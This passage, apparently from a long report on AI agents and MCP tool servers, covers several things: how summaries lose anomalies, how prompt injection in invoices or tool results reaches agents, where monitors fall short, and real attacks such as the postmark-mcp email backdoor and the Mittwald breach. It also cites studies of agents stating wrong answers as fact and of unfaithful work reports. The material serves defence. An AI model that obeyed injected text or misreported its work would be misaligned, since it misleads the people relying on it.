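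Written reasoning probably helps, although the evidence is mixed. When Kaynar and colleagues stopped agents from reasoning before they acted, the share of wrong answers given as fact rose from 17.3 to 25.6 per cent across all faults. Yang, Song and colleagues compared versions of Qwen with and without reasoning at two sizes, and the reasoning versions repeated plausible false content less often at both. But Kraishan found that reasoning models detected faults 9.3 percentage points less often than ordinary models from the same families.

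### How the losses add up

Suppose information about the changed account must pass through four steps, such as truncation, a sub-agent's report, compaction and the final answer. If each step keeps 80 per cent of the anomalies that reach it, the employee learns of only 0.8⁴, or about 41 per cent, of them.

Suppose the company adds a program that reads each raw result, catches half of all anomalies and alerts the employee directly. The program recovers half of the 59 per cent of anomalies that the summaries lose, so the employee learns of about 70 per cent in total.

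| Summarisation steps | Anomalies that reach the employee | With the extra check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 90% |
| 2 | 64% | 82% |
| 3 | 51% | 76% |
| 4 | 41% | 70% |

Without the check, each of the four steps would have to keep about 92 per cent to reach 70 per cent overall. One mediocre check on the raw results therefore helps as much as a large improvement in every summary.

The 80 per cent and the half are invented for illustration, and the 70 per cent also assumes that the check is as likely to catch an anomaly that the summaries lose as one they keep. If the check mostly catches the obvious anomalies that the summaries keep anyway, the total could be as low as 50 per cent. If it catches only anomalies that the summaries lose, the total would be 91 per cent.

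A program that compares account numbers is a nearly independent check, because the wording of an invoice can't affect the comparison. A second copy of the same model, reading the same text, will probably miss many of the same things.

The check also needs a source of information that the server doesn't control. *When Tools Silently Lie* (2026) tested agents that analyse data with tools. A second attempt worked well when the researchers had corrupted only one response, but agents still adopted wrong answers when the researchers corrupted the check too. Asking the document vendor to confirm its own account number would have the same weakness.

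### When condensing protects the agent

Leaving out part of a result can also block prompt injections. If a separate model without tools reads each invoice and returns only fixed fields, as CaMeL's quarantined model does, an injection in the invoice doesn't fit any field, so it never reaches the main model.

This works only if the raw text cannot reach the main model another way and ordinary software enforces the format of each field. For example, an amount must be a number, and a supplier must be an entry in the company's own list. Correctly formatted values can still be false, so something outside both models has to check them.

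An ordinary prose summary offers much less protection, since the model that writes it can paraphrase the instruction. The paraphrase may even be more convincing than the original, because it no longer looks like text from a stranger's invoice.

*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports a related problem, "authority collapse", in systems that condense an agent's memories. These systems kept a claim but dropped the limits its source had placed on its use. This happened in 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model. Storing each memory with a label of its authority eliminated the resulting unauthorised actions.

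That research concerns memory in general, but the text in an agent's memory can come from a tool server. For example, "the invoice requests payment to a new account" could become "the supplier has a new account", and next month's session would start from the second version.

Fixed fields also discard legitimate warnings. If an invoice includes a notice of new bank details and the form has no field for it, the main model never receives the notice. The company can reduce this loss by adding a yes-or-no field for anything unusual and having an employee read the original invoice whenever the answer is "yes". A malicious invoice could cause a wrong answer, but a yes-or-no answer can't carry an instruction. A false "yes" wastes a few minutes of the employee's time, while a false "no" leaves the company no worse off than it would be without the field.

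### Keeping the raw results

To investigate a bad payment, the company needs the result as it was before any model shortened it. The NSA recommends logging every call to a tool or model with its exact parameters, the identities involved and, where feasible, a hash of the result. It found that many implementations log only minimal details or nothing at all.

The company has to keep each result as well as its hash. The hash can show that a stored invoice hasn't changed since the host recorded it, but nobody can reconstruct the invoice from the hash. The host should store the result and its hash where the agent can't change them. Because the store will contain suppliers' private data, the company should also limit who can read it and how long it keeps each result.

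Storing results matters more for a remote server than for a pinned library, because the company can run the library again on the same file. The document server may no longer return the false number, so the stored result could be the only evidence of what it sent at the time of the payment.

The vendor could still claim that the company altered its own records. The NSA suggests adding cryptographic signatures to MCP messages, which the protocol doesn't provide by itself. A vendor that had signed the result would find it much harder to deny having sent it.

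Saving the results for the agent to consult later isn't enough. Salle and colleagues tried a form of compaction that wrote the whole conversation to a file and told the agent where to find it. None of the models did better than with an ordinary summary, and GPT-5.3-Codex's score for reproducing research papers fell from 0.38 to about 0.24. These scores measure task performance, not the detection of anomalies, but they are a reason to have a program check every raw result as it arrives.

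### Checking the fields that matter

The NSA advises organisations to treat every output as untrusted input to the next step, even if it comes from a component they have already vetted. It recommends inspecting and logging each tool's output before passing it on, with limits on length, scans for forbidden words and rules specific to the application. It warns that MCP-aware security proxies, which could do some of this, are still immature.

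Neither a scan for forbidden words nor a format check will find a changed account number. *SHIELDA* (2025) recommends adding checks on what a result means. For the invoice agent, the most useful one is to compare the account number with the one on file. A second program could count the invoices in the company's own folder and stop if the document server returned fewer.

These checks have to start from the raw result. Kaynar and colleagues built a monitor that mostly worked backwards from the agent's answer, checking in code whether its values appeared in any tool output and recalculating totals. A stronger model also supervised the agent once an error had appeared. Together they reduced wrong answers given as fact from 17.3 to 10.8 per cent. For incomplete data, the rate fell only from 38.3 to 32.1 per cent, because there was usually no error for the monitor to detect and the agent's total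 matched the rows it had received. Such a monitor would also accept "invoice 2291, 4,200 euros, ready to pay", since both numbers appear on the invoice.

Better prompts are easy to add but help only a little. When Kaynar and colleagues told agents to report unavailable data and never invent a value, wrong answers given as fact fell to 13.7 per cent overall, but incomplete data caused as many of them as before. Yang, Song and colleagues told six models to verify conflicting results with further tool calls. The rate at which the models repeated false search results fell from 75.4 to 70.0 per cent.

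*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) relays a recommendation to tie agents' status reports to records of the commands they ran and to checks of the system's actual state. For a payment, the host could copy the account number directly from the raw result and show it on the employee's screen beside the model's summary, with a link to the stored invoice. The employee would then see the number even if the summary left it out.

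If the document server supplied a false number, the screen and the log will both show that false number. The company can catch it by checking its own records, but it has none yet for a new supplier. An employee then has to call the supplier at a phone number that didn't come from the invoice.

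## What the recorded attacks show

The changed account number on invoice 2291 is an invented example, and researchers staged most of the attacks described so far. Invariant Labs set up the WhatsApp and GitHub thefts itself, and OX Security ran commands on live services to prove it could. Such demonstrations show that an attack works, but not whether criminals use it or how much harm it does.

Public reports document at least four attacks aimed at real users of tool servers between September 2025 and November 2026. A server for sending email secretly copied its users' messages, two criminal campaigns published fake servers that installed malware, and an intruder broke into a German web host through a tool server that the host ran for its customers. Only the web host has confirmed how much the attacker reached. The count excludes the theft of Cursor users' credentials through npm, because the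 malicious packages weren't tool servers. It also excludes flaws that researchers reported before anyone was known to have exploited them, such as the one at the hosting service Smithery.

### The postmark-mcp package

Postmark is a service that companies use to send email. One of its employees wrote an MCP server for it, called Postmark MCP, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails*. An outside developer copied the official code and published it on npm as postmark-mcp. Koi, the security company that exposed the package, says the developer used his real name and had a GitHub profile full of legitimate projects.

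The early versions worked as promised. Version 1.0.16, released on 17 September 2025, added a single line of code that blind-copied every email to an address the developer controlled. The other recipients couldn't see that address, and the agent received only confirmation that the email had been sent. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the server has been described as the first malicious MCP server found in the wild.

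Postmark says the developer built trust over 15 versions, and Koi describes programmers recommending the package to their teams. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) dates the first upload to 15 September, only two days before the malicious version, which leaves little time for that. If those dates are right, the package had almost no track record, and users probably trusted it more for its name than for its performance. Postmark had not published its own server on npm, so someone who looked there for the official one would have found the copy.

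Nobody has established how many installations sent emails to the developer, and Koi names no victims. Koi reports 1,500 downloads a week and assumes that a fifth were in active use. It counts each of those 300 as a separate organisation sending 10 to 50 emails a day, which gives what it calls a "guestimate" of 3,000 to 15,000 stolen emails a day. Paubox's *Malicious MCP server found in fake 'Postmark-MCP' package* gives 1,643 downloads in total. The number of victims could be far below 300, because one organisation can download a package many times and some of the downloads may have been of the harmless versions.

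The backdoor is well established. Koi's automated scanner flagged the change in behaviour, and its researchers then found the line in the code. Snyk's *Malicious Package Affecting postmark-mcp package* (2025), an advisory published nine days after the malicious release, classes versions 1.0.16 and later as malicious. Spectra Assure's database record *postmark-mcp* lists malware reports from four organisations. The developer didn't answer Koi's questions and deleted the package from npm, which stopped new downloads but left the installed copies running.

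A conventional program also calls its email library hundreds of times without reviewing each call, and a dishonest library could have added the same address. Koi's reason for arguing that MCP servers "aren't like regular npm packages", which is that agents use them repeatedly without review, therefore applies to ordinary libraries too. Pinning an earlier version would have protected a company from the attack, but a company that first installed the package after 17 September could have pinned the version with the backdoor.

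A sandbox probably wouldn't have prevented the theft. The server needed a connection to Postmark to do its job, and Postmark delivered the blind copies along with the original emails, so the theft required no other connection.

### The exposure at Smithery

Smithery is a registry that also builds and runs tool servers from code that developers submit. In June 2025, researchers at GitGuardian found that the build system didn't properly restrict which folder a submitted project could use. This let them read a file outside their own project that contained an access token for Fly.io, the cloud service where Smithery ran its customers' servers.

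Smithery's build system used the token to store finished servers, but the token also let its holder run commands on the machines. According to Fly.io's records, the token covered 3,243 applications, most of them hosted tool servers. To show the risk to users, the researchers recorded the traffic arriving at one server and found an API key in a request. They estimate that an attacker could have used the same method to collect thousands of clients' secrets for hundreds of services.

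GitGuardian reported the flaw on 13 June. Smithery replaced the token the next day and finished the repair on 15 June. GitGuardian says "no evidence of exploitation was found", and SC Media repeats this. GitGuardian doesn't say who looked for misuse, what records they had, or how long the flaw had existed before its researchers found it. Replacing Smithery's token did not cancel the clients' keys, so any that an intruder had already copied would have kept working.

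Reading all of a hosted server's code would not have protected a customer, because the fault was in the service that ran it. Ordinary cloud companies can make the same mistake. GitGuardian compares the case with the 2025 attack on Salesloft, in which attackers exploited the way the company stored OAuth secrets for its customers' accounts. An intruder at Smithery could also have changed the text the hosted servers returned to try to mislead the agents that read it.

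### The break-in at Mittwald

The best-documented attack of 2026 hit Mittwald, a German web host that mainly serves web agencies. Its MCP server let customers connect an AI assistant to mStudio, the company's control panel. Mittwald disclosed that an intruder exploited a flaw in this server and compromised 56 customer projects (Martin, 2026, *Alleged AI-aided cyberattack exploits assistant interface to breach German web host*).

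David (2026), in *MCP Security Best Practices After the Mittwald Breach*, sets out Mittwald's timeline of the attack. The intruder first tested the flaw on 21 October, then spent several days registering test accounts and behaving like an ordinary customer. On 27 October he opened another account and exploited the flaw five minutes later. Mittwald noticed unusual behaviour eight days later, on 4 November, and switched the server off the same day.

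The intruder took session tokens, which a service issues after a login so that the user doesn't have to log in for every request. The tokens let the intruder bypass the password and two-factor checks, because the customer had already completed both. Each token gave access to every project its owner could use. Mittwald later cancelled all the tokens and blocked API keys as a precaution. It has found no customer data published online, and it is telling affected customers individually whether the intruder retrieved their files, databases or mailboxes.

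According to Mittwald, the theft affected only customers who had used the MCP server. This is the clearest evidence in any of these cases that connecting a tool server can add risk, because the other customers used the same company and hosting but were unaffected. It doesn't show that the risk came from using an agent. Martin notes that the flaw could have been in Mittwald's own code or in an open-source MCP library, and a similar flaw in another interface that handled customers' tokens might have done as much damage. Cornelißen (2026), in *Mittwald*, writes that by 13 November the company had neither explained the flaw nor published the detailed report it had announced for that week.

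Mittwald also believes the intruder used AI tools, because its logs show only seconds between steps that would take a person much longer. An ordinary script is also fast, and the company did not immediately answer when Martin asked how it had distinguished AI tools from a script.

Attackers struck Mittwald again in the night before 12 November, this time through a flaw in the company's website. Mittwald said it had found no access to its internal systems. The second attack was part of the same crisis, but it provides no evidence about tool servers because it came through the website. The MCP server was still offline the next day, and Mittwald was directing customers to its command-line tool instead.

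### Fake servers that install malware

The remaining two attacks relied on persuading people to install a program. The Hacker News' *SmartLoader Attack Uses Trojanized Oura MCP Server to Deploy StealC Infostealer* (2026) describes a fake server for the Oura Ring, which records health data. The criminals copied a legitimate server and created at least five fake GitHub accounts to make the project look popular. They published the malicious version from another account, named the fake accounts as contributors, and submitted it to the registry MCP Market, which listed it.

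A programmer who checked the contributors would have found several people apparently working on the project. Straiker, the security company that discovered the campaign, considers the absence of the original author's name the giveaway, because a genuine copy would have credited that author. Anyone who started the fake server got SmartLoader, which fetches other malware, and then StealC, which steals passwords and data from cryptocurrency wallets. The Hacker News does not report how many victims there were.

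Criminals had hidden SmartLoader in game cheats and pirated software before they hid it in the tool server. Island, another security company, later confirmed about 7,600 malicious repositories on GitHub, some 800 of which posed as skills or MCP servers. They belong to the same SmartLoader operation as the Oura server, so they are not hundreds of separate attacks, and the number of repositories does not show how many victims there were.

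Island found that agents make this old trick more effective because they can bring up malicious repositories without being given a link, as Claude Code, Gemini and ChatGPT all did in its tests. A user who asks an agent to find a tool may skip the checks a programmer would make, and the false contributors and registry listing may mislead the agent as well.

The campaign that the security company Apiiro calls MIOU needed even less from the agent. The Hacker News' *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Target Claude and Cursor Users* (2026) reports that its fake servers began downloading malware before the agent's first tool call. ThreatRoundup's *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Rob You* (2026) summarises Apiiro's report of 26 November on two of these servers, which were advertised as tools for checking a user's points on the cryptocurrency exchanges Lighter and Aster. The instructions were to add the server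 to the configuration of Claude, Cursor or another host. In Apiiro's test, the server began downloading malware in the background about 18 seconds after the host started it.

The malware included a program that steals data and another that hijacks the clipboard. Clipboard hijackers commonly replace a copied wallet address with the thief's. Apiiro traced about $49,900 in payments since February to 23 wallets used by the hijacker. That total doesn't show how much came from people who had installed a fake tool server.

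An attack in May 2026 shows that malware can steal the same kinds of credentials as the fake tool servers, including an agent's, without posing as a tool server. VentureBeat reports that attackers published a malicious version of Nx Console, an extension for Visual Studio Code with more than 2.2 million installations. The malicious version collected access tokens for GitHub, cloud services and password stores, and it searched specifically for Claude Code's configuration files. The developers removed it within 11 minutes, so the number of installations doesn't indicate how many people were affected.

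### The cases compared

| Case | Could a malicious library have done the same? | Did the credentials set the extent of the harm? | Would review of each call have shown it? | Was the evidence in an unread result or log? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| postmark-mcp | Yes, if a program used it to send email | Partly. It copied only email sent through it, but emails can contain passwords | No. The server added the address after receiving the call | Probably in email logs. Koi found it in the code |
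| Fake Oura server | Yes | No. It stole whatever it found on the computer | No. The malware ran when the user launched it | Not in a tool result. Network records could have shown it |
| MIOU | Yes | No. It attacked the whole computer | No. The malware ran before any call | Not in a tool result. It left files on the disk |
| Mittwald | Not from one customer's computer, but a flawed web service could have | Yes. Each token opened all its owner's projects | No. The intruder used the tokens directly | Partly. Logs recorded his steps, but he imitated normal use |
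| Smithery, with no known misuse | No, but another hosting service could have had the same flaw | Yes. One token reached thousands of servers | No. An intruder could have bypassed the agents | Unknown. GitGuardian doesn't describe the logs |

This table offers much support for the dependency view. In the three cases of malicious code, the attacker could have done the same things through a library. The Mittwald and Smithery cases resemble failures at ordinary online services. None of the accounts describes an attacker misleading a model through a tool definition or a returned result, which is the danger the other two views emphasise.

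Approval prompts do not protect against a server that does something other than what was approved. With postmark-mcp, an employee could have checked the recipient, subject and text of every email and approved exactly what the agent had requested, and the server would still have sent something else. Prompts are useful when an agent has been misled, because they let a person check the call it is about to make, but these attackers did not need to mislead the agent.

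The credentials column is less uniform. At Mittwald, tokens limited to a single project would have kept the intruder out of the customer's other projects. At Smithery, a token that could only store finished servers would have done little to help an attacker take over running ones. But a user who gave the fake Oura server a restricted key would still have lost the passwords in their browser. Against that kind of malware, a sandbox that blocked the server from reading the browser's files would have protected the user more than a narrower key would.

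No case in the table depended on a summary leaving out an abnormal tool result. The closest example is the email logs, which Koi tells users to search for the developer's domain. A program that compared the recipients in the email service's log with those in the agent's calls would have found the extra address on the first email.

### Why the record is incomplete

All the malicious servers on record had downloadable code. Koi could scan postmark-mcp because anyone can download it from npm, and the other fake servers were on GitHub. A remote vendor that altered one account number in a thousand would leave no package to scan. A payment caused by a hostile tool definition would appear in the company's log, if it kept one, only as an authorised call. So attacks on models could be happening without appearing in the record.

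Prompt injection may also be absent from the recorded attacks because criminals have easier methods. A criminal who can get someone to run a program doesn't need prompt injection, and the program works whichever model the victim uses. Prompt injection makes more sense for an attacker who can't install code, such as a supplier who sends a dishonest invoice. It is unclear from the known cases how much of the absence is due to poor detection and how much to criminals preferring easier methods.

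Most of the reports come from security companies, which have an interest in making the danger sound large. Koi ends its account by advertising a product that blocks packages like postmark-mcp. This is a reason to treat the figure of 300 organisations with caution, but not to doubt the malicious line, which other researchers could check. News reports can also add errors. Infosecurity Magazine says the line in postmark-mcp allowed the server to reset passwords, whereas Koi says it copied password-reset emails.

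A company that has suffered a break-in may prefer to describe its attacker as unusually sophisticated, which is another reason to be cautious about Mittwald's claim that AI tools were involved. Mittwald's dates and its count of 56 projects are more useful, though they are also self-reported.

The largest numbers in this field measure exposure rather than attacks. ITPro reports OX Security's figure of up to 200,000 servers potentially at risk. Trend Micro estimates that between 600 and 1,650 of the more than 19,000 repositories it examined contain exploitable flaws. It also found that only 4.1 per cent of the vulnerabilities its AI system identified were exploitable. Even an exploitable flaw may be in a server that nobody uses or that no attacker has noticed.

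Nobody can calculate a useful attack rate from the known cases. Dividing the few known malicious servers by the 78,140 in AgentMarketIndex's list would give a small but unreliable figure, because many of those servers have no measured use and the number of undiscovered attacks is unknown. A useful rate would require knowing how many organisations have connected servers and how many of those have suffered an attack. A fair comparison with libraries would also have to account for how long and how thoroughly people have searched each for malicious code. Companies have scanned library registries for years, while the first malicious MCP server on record dates from September 2025.
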